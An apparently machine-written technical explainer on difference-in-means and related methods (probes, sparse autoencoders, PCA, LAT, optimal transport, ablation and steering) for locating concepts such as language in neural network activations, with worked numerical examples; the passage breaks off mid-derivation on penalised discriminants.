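# Difference-in-means and other simple baselines for locating concepts in neural networks, and how to compare new methods with them fairly

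## What it means to locate a concept in a neural network

A difference in means is one of the simplest tools for finding where a neural network represents a concept. A researcher runs the network on inputs that contain the concept and on inputs that do not, averages the network's internal numbers over each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what networks compute between input and output, also has methods that need much more computation, some of which involve training a second network to describe the first. It is hard to settle whether these methods find anything that the subtraction misses, partly because researchers mean several different things when they write that a concept "is" somewhere in a network.

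### A French sentence inside a language model

Suppose a language model receives the sentence "Le chat dort sur le canapé" (the cat is sleeping on the sofa). The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an initial list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part consists of attention heads, which move information between token positions. For example, "chat" is also an English word, so its initial vector doesn't show which language it is in, but a head that copies information from "Le" could identify it as French. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to the numbers in it, and compresses the result again. The numbers in the longer vector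 are called neurons. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, counted 458,752 neurons in Mistral-7B, a small model by current standards.

Both parts add their output to the vector and leave what was there in place. The running sum at a position is the residual stream, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

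rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the attention output of layer i, mᵢ is the MLP output, and r₀ is the token's initial vector. So whatever marks "dort" as French in r₀ stays in the sum through all the later layers, unless some component writes a vector that cancels it.

An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer for one token, or for one image patch in a vision model. It can be the residual stream or the MLP's inner vector, so a paper has to specify which.

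### What counts as a concept

In practice, researchers specify a concept such as French with a contrast set, which consists of inputs labelled as positives if they contain the concept and negatives if they do not. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, labelled passages from European Parliament proceedings by language. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, had a language model write the positives and, for each concept, trained their methods on 72 texts that contained it and 72 that did not.

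The negative examples do as much to define the concept as the positive ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of politicians. If every negative is some other person's name, the search may find whatever responds to politics in general. If the negatives are random tokens, it may find whatever responds to people. Similarly, if French text is compared only with English, Latin-derived vocabulary or accented letters would separate the two groups, and only Spanish or Italian negatives would expose the mistake. Wu and colleagues add hard negatives to their test data, using texts that contain a related word in a sense that should not count.

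Concepts and activations can also apply to different units of text. French is a property of a passage, while activations belong to tokens. Gurnee and colleagues average the activations over the passage, but concede that the average cannot distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so they had to check individual tokens. Wu and colleagues score every token and keep the highest score, so one strong response is enough to flag a whole text.

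### What a localisation claim can name

One way to locate French in a network is to find a direction within a layer, meaning one weight for each number in the layer's activation. The weighted sum of those numbers should be high on French tokens and low on others. No single number needs to track French by itself.

Locating a concept can also mean finding a set of neurons or attention heads. Naming individual neurons makes more sense inside the MLP than in the residual stream, whose axes are mostly arbitrary. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each number of the inner vector separately, which makes single neurons more likely to have separate meanings. When Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for the components behind subject-verb agreement, the sets they found were about a hundred times smaller when they used neurons from the inner vector instead of the MLP's compressed output.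 Many neurons still respond to several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues found three early-layer neurons that respond to "social security" and to many other things, but the sum of their activations identifies the phrase almost perfectly.

A direction and a set of neurons can both serve as the location of the same concept. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) measures how well methods force a model's output into one of 32 languages. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a direction and a set of neurons scored almost the same for French (96.4 and 96.5 out of 100).

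A coarser way to locate a concept is to name only a layer. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and measured how evenly each learned feature was active across the five languages. In the twelve-layer models, but not the four-layer one, the early and late layers were more language-specific and the middle layers were largely shared, so there were at least two candidates for "the French layer".

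Finally, a claim can name a position in the input. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two different tokens as two separate units, since it may matter at "chat" and do nothing at "canapé". A vector can also encode position unintentionally. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows that in image models, a vector learned from pictures with stripes on one side can end up representing stripes on that side. The paper also shows that vectors for the same concept at different layers are generally not interchangeable. With common nonlinear functions between the layers, often no single later vector can reproduce an earlier one's effect on every input. A claim that a direction represents a concept is therefore incomplete unless it names the layer.

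### The families of methods

Difference-in-means finds a direction for a concept by subtracting the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. The method, which Wu and colleagues call DiffMean, needs labels but no training.

Linear probes also yield directions. Training adjusts the probe's weights until the weighted sum predicts the label as well as possible. Gurnee and colleagues limit the probe to a handful of neurons, and when the limit is one, it identifies a single neuron.

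Gradient attribution instead starts from the model's output and estimates how changing each component would affect it. The researcher picks a quantity to explain, such as how far the model favours a French next word over an English one, computes its gradient with respect to every component, and multiplies each gradient by the component's activation or by a change in it. Integrated gradients, a popular variant, averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one. Basic attribution scores all components in one backward pass, while changing them one by one takes a run of the model for each. However, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Matryoshka Attribution* that the estimates can be unreliable.

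Mask learning assigns every component a number between 0 and 1. Lowering that number replaces the component's normal activation with a substitute, such as its activation on a different input. Training searches for a small set of components that preserves the behaviour when the rest are replaced. The same paper, which proposes a mask-learning method of its own, describes the older versions as unstable, with many settings to tune.

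A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network trained without concept labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, but the researcher must still work out which feature, if any, represents French. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, did this for several languages by keeping the features that were active in all of 100 sentences and discarding those that were also consistently active on random tokens. This typically left fewer than five features per language.

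### Readable, encoded, used

Localisation claims also vary in strength. The weakest is that the concept is readable, meaning that some classifier can tell positives from negatives using the activations at a layer. A stronger claim is that the concept is encoded at this place, so that the named direction or neuron follows the concept across varied texts, not just something that tends to accompany it. The strongest is that the model uses the concept there, so that changing the activation at that place changes the output as expected for that concept. Nicolson and colleagues built an artificial image dataset largely because researchers could use earlier datasets to test whether a network represents a concept but not whether its predictions depend on it.

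A common measure of readability is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three French sentences score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 along some direction, and two English sentences score 0.6 and 0.1. The French sentence scores higher in five of the six French-English pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUROC also depends on the contrast set, since the same direction could score 1 against English and 0.5 against Italian.

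Concepts are often easy to read from a network's activations. Armstrong and colleagues used a linear classifier to read the school subject of an exam question, such as biomedicine or the humanities, with over 85% accuracy. But none of the 939,008 neurons in three models had more than 60% of its activity on a single subject. This rules out neurons dedicated to one subject, at least at that threshold. The subject could still correspond to a direction, and the linear classifier is itself a direction.

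Evidence that a network uses a concept has to come from intervention, and the two standard kinds are ablation and steering. Ablation removes a component's activation, or replaces it with zero or an average, to see what the output loses. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) describes a test that fixes neurons for German at their mean value on English text and measures how much worse the model predicts. Ablating a direction d of unit length means subtracting from the activation x its component along d, which leaves x − (x·d)d. Steering adds a vector to the activations during a run. If adding a vector for French makes the model answer an English question in French, the vector has some influence on the output. The answer should still make sense, so *CLaS-Bench* combines the share of outputs in the right language with a rating of their relevance.

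A probe can detect a concept that the model doesn't use. For example, the initial vector for "dort" already marks the word as French. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a probe may well detect French at a layer after which no component uses that information. The probe's AUROC would be just as high whether or not the model used it. Gurnee and colleagues tested use directly, on single neurons that are active almost only in French text. Fixing such a neuron at zero raised prediction loss on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, and others may well carry the same information, so the experiment shows that the model hardly depends on this neuron but doesn't show that the neuron is unused.

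In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) report a starker gap for whole sets of neurons, in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They used an established rule that selects neurons by how exclusively they are active for one language. Masking the Vietnamese set raised Llama 2 7B's score on a Vietnamese reading test from 37.2% to 38.3%, while masking equally many random neurons lowered it to 36.0%. Masking neurons that Le and Li chose by their estimated contribution to the output lowered the score to 22.3%, about what guessing achieves with four options. The same mask also lowered the English score from 45.8% to 35.2%, so the model uses those neurons for much more than Vietnamese.

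Activity can still help identify the neurons a model uses. Armstrong and colleagues also selected neurons by activity, but with a different rule, and masking 2% of the neurons for a language damaged that language at least 37 times as much as the others. For school subjects the ratio never passed 2.4, though the two figures rest on different measures (prediction loss and accuracy). The details of the rule seem to matter a lot. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports up to 4.9 times more damage per neuron from a rule that compares whole distributions of activity, including negative values. The rule that failed in Le and Li's masking test also selected the neurons that scored 96.5 for French on CLaS-Bench. The models and tasks differ, but the results need not conflict, because steering tests what a set of neurons can cause when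 their activity is increased, while ablation tests what the model can no longer do without them.

Failed ablations need the same care. Wong and colleagues removed the top two SAE features for a language at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that prediction got worse almost only in that language. But removing the English features made almost no difference at most layers, even though the model writes fluent English and so must use English somewhere. Wong and colleagues suspect that English is spread over so many features that removing two has little effect.

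## How a difference in means is computed

The formula for difference-in-means fits on one line, but researchers must make several decisions before and after the subtraction, so two papers can use the same name for procedures that give different answers.

### From a contrast set to a score

The researcher runs the network on the contrast set and records one vector per token at the chosen layer. After deciding which tokens to keep, they compute

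w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the mean activation on the positives and μ⁻ is the mean on the negatives. The score of a new activation h is the dot product h · w, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the positives are (3, 1) and (5, 3), and the negatives are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The positive mean is (4, 2) and the negative mean is (1, 0), so w = (3, 2). The positives then score 11 and 21, and the negatives score 5 and 1.

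Turning scores into yes-or-no answers requires a threshold. A simple choice is the score of the midpoint between the two means. Here the midpoint is (2.5, 1), which scores 3 × 2.5 + 2 × 1 = 9.5. A new activation (3, 0) scores 9, so it counts as negative. With this threshold, an activation is always assigned to the class with the nearer mean. In this case, (3, 0) is 2 units from the negative mean and about 2.24 from the positive one.

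*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) uses the same geometry to check how well two groups separate. It projects every activation onto the line through the two means, with their midpoint as the centre. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the line as starting from the overall mean instead. The midpoint and the overall mean are the same when the groups are equally large. But if only 1% of the examples are positive, the overall mean is very close to the negative mean, and a threshold there would classify roughly half the negatives as positive.

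Even the midpoint can be a poor threshold when one group is more spread out or much rarer than the other. Wu and colleagues therefore pick the threshold that gives the best F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that contain the concept) and recall (the share of texts with the concept that the method flags). AUROC needs no threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores.

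Many researchers also divide w by its length. In the example the length is √13, or about 3.61, so the score of 9 becomes 2.50 and the threshold becomes 2.63. This doesn't change which activations score higher. The length matters for steering, though, because adding the original w to the average negative activation gives exactly the average positive one: (1, 0) + (3, 2) = (4, 2). Wu and colleagues discard this length and multiply the unit vector by a strength that they tune for each concept.

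### Which tokens to average

Wu and colleagues put every token of every training text into the averages. This is convenient, because nobody has to mark where in the text the concept appears, but it dilutes the signal. Suppose that only a share p of the tokens in positive texts carry the concept, with mean μᶜ, and that the rest look like tokens from negative texts. Then

μ⁺ = pμᶜ + (1 − p)μ⁻, so w = p(μᶜ − μ⁻).

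w still points in the right direction, but if p is 0.1, it is only a tenth as long as it would be with perfect token labels, while random variation in the other tokens still affects both averages. With few training texts, that variation could noticeably change w's direction. Long texts also count for more than short ones because they contribute more tokens.

An alternative is to keep one token per text, often the last, because attention can carry information to it from all earlier tokens. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a more general method, which computes a separate difference for each layer and token position and then selects one. With 32 layers and five positions, there would be 160 candidates. In earlier work, some researchers selected by hand the vector with the strongest or most interpretable effect on the output, and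 others used a statistic such as the similarity between candidates. Because both approaches choose among many candidates, the selected vector needs to be tested on held-out data.

The choice of token can also change what a vector does. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares steering vectors averaged over a model's answer with vectors taken from activations at a boundary position. The answer-based vectors steered the model better, but removing their component along the main boundary direction made steering consistently worse. The average over the answer therefore seems to combine the boundary direction, which accounts for part of its effect, with at least one other component.

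### One score for a whole text

A detector still has to combine its token scores into one score per text. Suppose text A has token scores 0, 0, 0 and 8, while text B has 3, 3, 3 and 3. Text A has the higher maximum (8 versus 3), but text B has the higher mean (3 versus 2). Taking the mean of the scores is the same as averaging the activations first and scoring the result, because the dot product is linear, whereas taking the maximum requires scoring every token.

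This choice is easy to lose track of. Wu and colleagues define detection in their AxBench benchmark with the maximum over tokens, but their results section describes a mean.

The most detailed comparison of pooling rules is in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* by Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025). They used three image datasets and three text datasets whose labels mark which image patches or words belong to each concept. The concepts include dogs, brick, anger, and counterclaims in student essays. They took activations from three models, computed concept vectors in several ways, and used validation data to choose the best layer and threshold separately for each concept and pooling rule.

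One of their concept vectors, the mean prototype, is simply the average of the positives. This is closer to difference-in-means than it sounds, because they had already centred the activations by subtracting the training mean. If a share π of the training activations is positive, that mean is πμ⁺ + (1 − π)μ⁻, and what remains of the positive average is

μ⁺ − [πμ⁺ + (1 − π)μ⁻] = (1 − π)(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

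That is w again, only shorter. (They also normalised the activations, so the match with the usual recipe isn't exact.) For these vectors in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, the F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Last token | Mean over tokens | Summary token | Maximum over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.315 | 0.551 | 0.531 | 0.754 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.393 | 0.624 | 0.622 | 0.786 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.332 | 0.480 | 0.439 | 0.533 |
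| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.401 | 0.484 | 0.486 | 0.591 |
| El Capitan (reviews) | 0.434 | 0.505 | 0.503 | 0.525 |
| GoEmotions (comments) | 0.172 | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.330 |

The image models have a special summary token. The text models have none, so Goldberg and colleagues averaged the token activations and fitted separate concept vectors to the averages.

The maximum scores highest in every row, although its margin on El Capitan is within the uncertainty. Across all models and types of concept vector on these six datasets, it had the highest average F1 in 47 of 48 combinations, and the methods compared included asking the model whether the concept is present. On COCO, the maximum scores about 0.20 higher than the mean, enough to reverse many comparisons between methods.

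Goldberg and colleagues explain this by the shape of the score distribution. On OpenSurfaces, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it, but most images with the concept had at least one such token. They call these extreme tokens SuperActivators. To see how far the useful signal extends, they kept the maximum rule and varied the threshold so that the top 5%, 10% or more of the concept's own tokens would pass. For most concepts in the Llama model, detection was best when only the top 5–10% passed. Using the same 10% threshold for every concept still beat the best rival method on seven of eight datasets (the six above and two synthetic ones).

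They also offer a theory of how the extreme scores arise. Take an attention head that both reads and writes along the concept direction. If sᵢ is the concept score of token i, the head changes it to

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼsⱼ

where λ is the strength of the writing and the attention weight αᵢⱼ increases with γsᵢsⱼ, γ being the strength of the reading. A high-scoring token therefore attends mostly to other high-scoring tokens and adds their scores to its own. The gap between any two tokens grows by a factor of 1 + λγV, where V is the average spread of the scores under the head's attention. If a few tokens start out well ahead of the rest, gaps near the top grow fastest. After enough layers, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the high scores become nearly equal relative to their size. The theory takes the initial lead as given, and Goldberg and colleagues say they can't yet explain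 where it comes from.

The 5–10% figure is a little hard to interpret, because the maximum rule needs a strict threshold even if the concept's middling tokens carry useful evidence. Suppose each token in a negative text has an independent 2% chance of passing the threshold. In a text of 100 tokens, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so the detector would wrongly flag most negative texts of that length. An intermediate rule, such as averaging the five highest scores, would help to show whether the middling tokens carry useful evidence.

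The datasets also favour the maximum to some extent. Goldberg and colleagues chose Pascal and OpenSurfaces partly because concepts there need not fill the whole image, and they built the GoEmotions texts by surrounding an emotional comment with neutral sentences. In a synthetic sarcasm dataset, the maximum performed best in only one of eight combinations, and they could not determine why. The mean may work well for a concept like French, which covers a whole passage.

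### Matched pairs and the choice of layer

Some contrast sets consist of matched pairs, such as the same prompt with two opposite answers, while others are two unpaired groups of texts. For matched pairs, many papers compute the difference within each pair and average the results, which is equivalent to subtracting the two group means. In the two-number example, pairing (3, 1) with (1, 1) and (5, 3) with (1, −1) gives differences of (2, 0) and (4, 4), which average to (3, 2). Swapping the partners gives (2, 2) and (4, 2), which also average to (3, 2).

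The benefit of pairing comes from the data. If both members of a pair share a topic, a length and a style, those properties cancel, so w contains fewer differences unrelated to the concept. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers the ideal case, in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same fixed vector. The average difference then equals that vector.

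The researcher also has to choose a layer. When Goldberg and colleagues chose it separately for each concept in the Llama model, the best layer for most image concepts was about 78–90% of the way through the network, while the best layers for text concepts were more scattered. Wu and colleagues instead fixed two layers per model in advance, using layers for which trained SAEs were available.

### Ranking single neurons and heads

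Difference-in-means can also rank individual neurons. If h is the inner vector of an MLP, each entry of w is one neuron's average activation on the positives minus its average on the negatives. Sorting the neurons by the size of this difference takes almost no extra work, but the ranking depends heavily on the scale of each neuron's activations.

Suppose neuron A's mean activation differs by 10 between the groups, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group. Neuron B's mean differs by only 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ranking by the raw difference puts A first, but dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives 0.5 for A and 2 for B, which reverses the order. If the activations are normally distributed, B is also a much better detector than A, with an AUROC of about 0.92 compared with about 0.64.

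The scale of an activation is also partly arbitrary. Doubling a neuron's activation and halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged, but it doubles the neuron's raw difference while the standardised difference stays the same. Raw differences can still indicate influence, since a neuron whose activation changes more may add more to the residual stream. A fair ranking by influence would also have to include the output weights.

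The same problem affects the full direction. Difference-in-means gives A a weight of 10 and B a weight of 1, so A contributes a difference of 100 to the score with a standard deviation of 200, while B contributes a difference of 1. If the two neurons vary independently, the combined score has a standardised difference of about 0.505, which is hardly better than A alone and far worse than B alone. The usual remedy is whitening, which rescales activations by their spread before the comparison.

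Ranking by AUROC also avoids the scale problem. Wu and colleagues rank SAE features this way. They take each feature's highest activation in every training text, compute the feature's AUROC from these values, and keep the feature with the highest AUROC. With thousands of features and only 144 texts, some features will score well by chance, so the chosen feature's AUROC on those texts overestimates how well it would do on new ones.

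An attention head outputs a vector, so a researcher must first reduce it to a number, for instance by projecting it onto w. Goldberg and colleagues also used the head's weights. They fitted one direction from differences in means before the attention step and another after it, with an adjustment for spread. They then measured how strongly each head attends along the first direction and writes along the second, and compared the results with 5,000 random directions. In every model, at least one head stood out for each concept, and the median was six heads. They removed heads in order of this ranking and compared the effect with 64 random orders. In 80 of 83 cases, the ranked order shrank the gap between the highest-scoring tokens and typical ones more than the random orders did. This gap is in concept scores within the layer, so the result doesn't show how much these heads affect the model's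 output.

### Principal components, LAT and optimal transport

Several other methods start from the same activations but summarise them differently. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Applied to the positives alone, as Wu and colleagues do in one of their baselines, it picks the unit vector u that maximises

Σᵢ [u · (hᵢ⁺ − μ⁺)]².

This formula doesn't use the negatives. In the worked example, the positives differ from their mean by (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the first component points along (1, 1) wherever the negatives are. If the positives are French texts, the first component could easily capture the difference between news and recipes.

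A more promising option is to apply PCA to the differences between positives and negatives, δₖ = hₖ⁺ − hₖ⁻. The result depends heavily on whether the implementation centers its inputs. Standard PCA subtracts their mean, which here is w itself, so if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, nothing would be left. More generally, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* points out that the first principal component follows the largest variance among the differences, which may not be the concept.

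For example, the differences (2, 0) and (4, 4) have the average w = (3, 2). Subtracting w gives (−1, −2) and (1, 2), and PCA then returns the direction (1, 2), about 30 degrees from w. Without the subtraction, PCA returns a direction about 8 degrees from w. Swapping partners between the two pairs leaves w unchanged but changes the centred PCA direction to (1, 0).

*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes a version that avoids this problem. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members and runs PCA on the results, δₖ/2 and −δₖ/2. These average to zero, so PCA's centering step doesn't remove w. PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, so *EasySteer* uses the labels to flip the vector if the negatives score higher on average.

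Linear artificial tomography (LAT), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, also applies PCA to differences. In the version that Wu and colleagues tested, the pairs are random draws from all the activations, positive and negative together, and each difference is scaled to length 1:

δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

If half the activations are positive, about half of these pairs contain two positives or two negatives, and their differences say nothing about the gap between the groups. Leaving the scaling aside, the covariance of the differences is

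2(Σ + ¼wwᵀ)

where Σ is the covariance within each group, taken to be the same for both. This is just twice the covariance of all the activations pooled together, so random pairing adds no information about the labels. LAT can find the concept only if the gap between the groups is large compared with everything else that varies.

Suppose the group means are 2 apart along one axis, where the standard deviation within each group is 0.5. Along a second axis, unrelated to the concept, the standard deviation is 2. The pooled variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 on the concept axis and 4 on the other, so the first principal component lies along the second axis and its AUROC is 0.5. Difference-in-means finds the concept axis, where the AUROC is above 0.99. Scaling the differences to length 1 changes these variances but not which axis has the larger one.

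Wu and colleagues also report that LAT did about as well on positive texts alone as on both groups. That fits the derivation, since random pairing makes little use of the labels. LAT could still pick up some signal from positive texts because their tokens differ in how strongly they carry the concept.

The objection to random pairs doesn't apply to every use of PCA. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, PCA on positive-minus-negative differences was the strongest method in the main steering comparison. When the pairs have a consistent order and the concept dominates their differences, PCA may help by giving less weight to variation specific to a few pairs.

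Optimal transport generalises difference-in-means in another direction. It is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, usually the average squared distance moved. For two normal distributions, the best map from negatives to positives is

T(h) = μ⁺ + A(h − μ⁻)

where the matrix A stretches and rotates the negatives until their spread matches that of the positives. If the spreads already match, A does nothing and T(h) = h + w, which is ordinary steering with a difference in means. Otherwise the two disagree. For a single number, A is the ratio of the standard deviations. If the negatives have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the positives have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, an activation of 1 moves to 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Adding the difference in means would move it to 4.

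However, A needs much more data. For activations of 4,096 numbers, each group's covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while its mean has 4,096. A version that needs less data treats each number separately and ignores how the numbers vary together.

### Origins and a recent use

Subtracting vectors to isolate a meaning is older than today's language models. In 2013, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig showed that differences between word vectors capture relations between words, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used differences between pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a gender direction. Concept activation vectors, introduced in 2018, are directions in the inner layers of image classifiers, found by training a linear classifier on labelled examples instead of by subtraction. For DiffMean itself, Wu and colleagues cite Marks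 and Tegmark's paper on how language models represent true and false statements, which first appeared in 2023.

Difference-in-means has since become a subroutine in other systems. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) gives a language-model agent a few simple tools and a database of 26 million activations, each stored with the text around it. One of the tools takes two sets of vectors and returns the difference of their means, scaled to length 1. To find out what an unknown activation represents, the agent looks up similar activations, guesses a theme from their texts, builds a direction for that theme, removes the direction from the activation and searches again with what is left. The agent can also use a zero vector as the negative set, so that the tool returns the mean of the positives. Because the database stores activations with the overall mean removed, the mean of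 the positives is nearly a difference in means when the concept is rare, by the same algebra as for the mean prototypes.

To detect a named concept, the agent writes 25 minimal-pair sentences, computes the difference in means, and scores each new text by its highest-scoring token. On ten AxBench concepts, this method averaged an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.704 for the SAE features whose labels had defined the concepts. On hard negatives alone, the averages were 0.856 and 0.693. These results depend on the quality of the agent's sentences as well as on the subtraction, and ten concepts is a small sample.

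## Where a concept is encoded and what detects it best

Difference-in-means uses only the two group averages, not how the activations vary around them. A trained classifier can use that variation to detect the concept more accurately, sometimes by putting a large weight on a neuron that doesn't respond to the concept. The best detector can therefore be a poor guide to where the network encodes the concept.

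### Two neurons with shared noise

Suppose that neuron 1 responds to the concept but also picks up noise, meaning anything unrelated to the concept, such as the topic of the text. Neuron 2 picks up most of the same noise and doesn't respond to the concept. In symbols,

x₁ = 2t + c + e₁
x₂ = c + e₂

where t is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, c is the shared noise with variance 1, and e₁ and e₂ are each neuron's own noise with variance 0.25. The difference in means is w = (2, 0), and the covariance matrix within each group is

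Σ = [[1.25, 1], [1, 1.25]].

If the noise is normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the gap between the groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation within a group. Scoring by w uses only neuron 1, so d is 2/√1.25, or about 1.79, and the AUROC is about 0.90.

Neuron 2 on its own has an AUROC of 0.5, but it gives a fairly good estimate of the noise in neuron 1. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes c completely and lowers the noise variance from 1.25 to 0.5, even though it brings in e₂. Subtracting 0.8x₂ is slightly better and gives a variance of 0.45. No other weighted sum of the two neurons does better than this one, which is the linear discriminant:

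v = Σ⁻¹w ≈ (4.44, −3.56)

Its AUROC is about 0.98. Anyone who took the weights in v to show where the concept is encoded would conclude that neuron 2 encodes it almost as strongly as neuron 1, with the opposite sign.

The size of the error depends on how much noise the neurons share. If c had a variance of 0.05 instead of 1, the weight on neuron 2 would be only a sixth as large as the weight on neuron 1.

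### Patterns and filters

Brain researchers ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on recordings from many sensors and then read the weights as a map of the brain. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter from a pattern. A filter, such as v, specifies how to combine the channels to extract a signal, while a pattern, such as w, specifies how strongly the signal appears in each channel. Because a filter has to cancel noise as well as pick up the signal, its weights reflect both.

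They also show how to turn a filter into a pattern. For a single concept, the pattern a is

a ∝ Σₓv

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the activations pooled together. This amounts to computing each neuron's covariance with the classifier's score. Using the covariance within groups gives the same direction here: the first entry is 1.25 × 4.44 − 3.56 = 2, and the second is 4.44 − 1.25 × 3.56 = 0. For linear discriminants and ordinary least-squares classifiers, the conversion always gives back the direction of the difference in means. Training such a classifier improves detection but adds nothing to the map.

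Haufe and colleagues tested this on simulated recordings from 64 channels in an eight-by-eight grid. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners. They then measured how well each method's weights correlated with the true pattern of the signal:

| Weights | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
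| Logistic regression | 0.44 |
| Logistic regression, penalty favouring few nonzero weights | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression, penalty on squared weights | 0.76 |
| Each channel's correlation with the label | 0.87 |
| Patterns converted from the classifiers | 0.96–0.99 |
| Each channel's covariance with the label | 0.96–0.99 |

The last row is difference-in-means up to a constant factor. All the classifiers put large weights on the upper-right corner, which contained no signal, and the weights there were stable enough across the simulations to pass a significance test. The simulated data follow the linear model that the conversion assumes, so the results show how misleading filters can be, but they don't measure how often this happens in real networks.

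The correlation with the label did worse than the covariance because it divides by each channel's standard deviation. This nearly hid the signal in the upper-left corner, where the distractor was strong. The same division helped to rank neurons as detectors in the previous section, so a good ranking for detection can miss neurons that encode the concept. However, Haufe and colleagues consider correlations useful when a recording contains huge artefacts that are weakly related to the label, because these artefacts can dominate a map of covariances.

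Brain researchers still use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, applies it to classifiers trained on magnetic recordings of brain activity. The distinction also applies to sparse autoencoders, which have two vectors for every feature. The encoder's vector determines when the feature is active, and the decoder's vector is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore treat the encoder as a detector and the decoder's vector as the feature's representation.

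Patterns don't show which neurons a network uses, although Haufe and colleagues motivate them with the example of a surgeon who needs to know where to cut without damaging a brain function. Suppose that the later layers of a network use x₁ − 0.8x₂ to detect the concept. Neuron 2 doesn't encode the concept, so its entry in the pattern is zero, but fixing it at its mean would lower the AUROC of this score from 0.98 to 0.90. Ablation or a gradient could reveal that the network uses neuron 2, but a difference in means can't.

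### When the two directions agree

The two directions agree if the noise is uncorrelated across neurons and equally large in each. Then Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, so Σ⁻¹w = w/σ².

Difference-in-means can be a poor detector even when the noise is uncorrelated. In the previous section's example, neuron A had a larger mean difference than neuron B but far more noise. The discriminant divides each neuron's mean difference by its variance, which gives weights of 0.025 for A and 4 for B. Its AUROC is about 0.93, slightly above the 0.92 of B alone, whereas difference-in-means scores about 0.64.

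The two directions agree exactly when w is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that Σw is a multiple of w. This can happen even when the noise is unequal or correlated. If the concept raised both neurons in the first example by 2, then w would be (2, 2) and Σw would be 2.25w. The directions would agree despite the strongly correlated noise, because using one neuron to cancel the other's noise would also cancel the concept.

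A linear discriminant is difference-in-means applied to whitened activations. Whitening transforms activations to z = Σ^(−1/2)h, so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The difference in means of the whitened activations is Σ^(−1/2)w, and its dot product with z is wᵀΣ⁻¹h, which is the discriminant's score.

Logistic regression, the most common linear probe, aims at the same direction under these assumptions. For two normal distributions with the same covariance, the log of the odds that h is a positive is

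log[P(t = 1 | h) / P(t = 0 | h)] = wᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

because the terms that are quadratic in h cancel. Logistic regression fits a linear function to these log odds, so with enough data its weights approach Σ⁻¹w.

Real contrast sets are often too small for this. With 4,096 numbers per activation and a few hundred examples, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, and a linear classifier can usually separate the training examples perfectly in many different ways. The choice of penalty then has a large influence on the probe's direction. A discriminant with a penalty on squared weights has the direction

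v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹w

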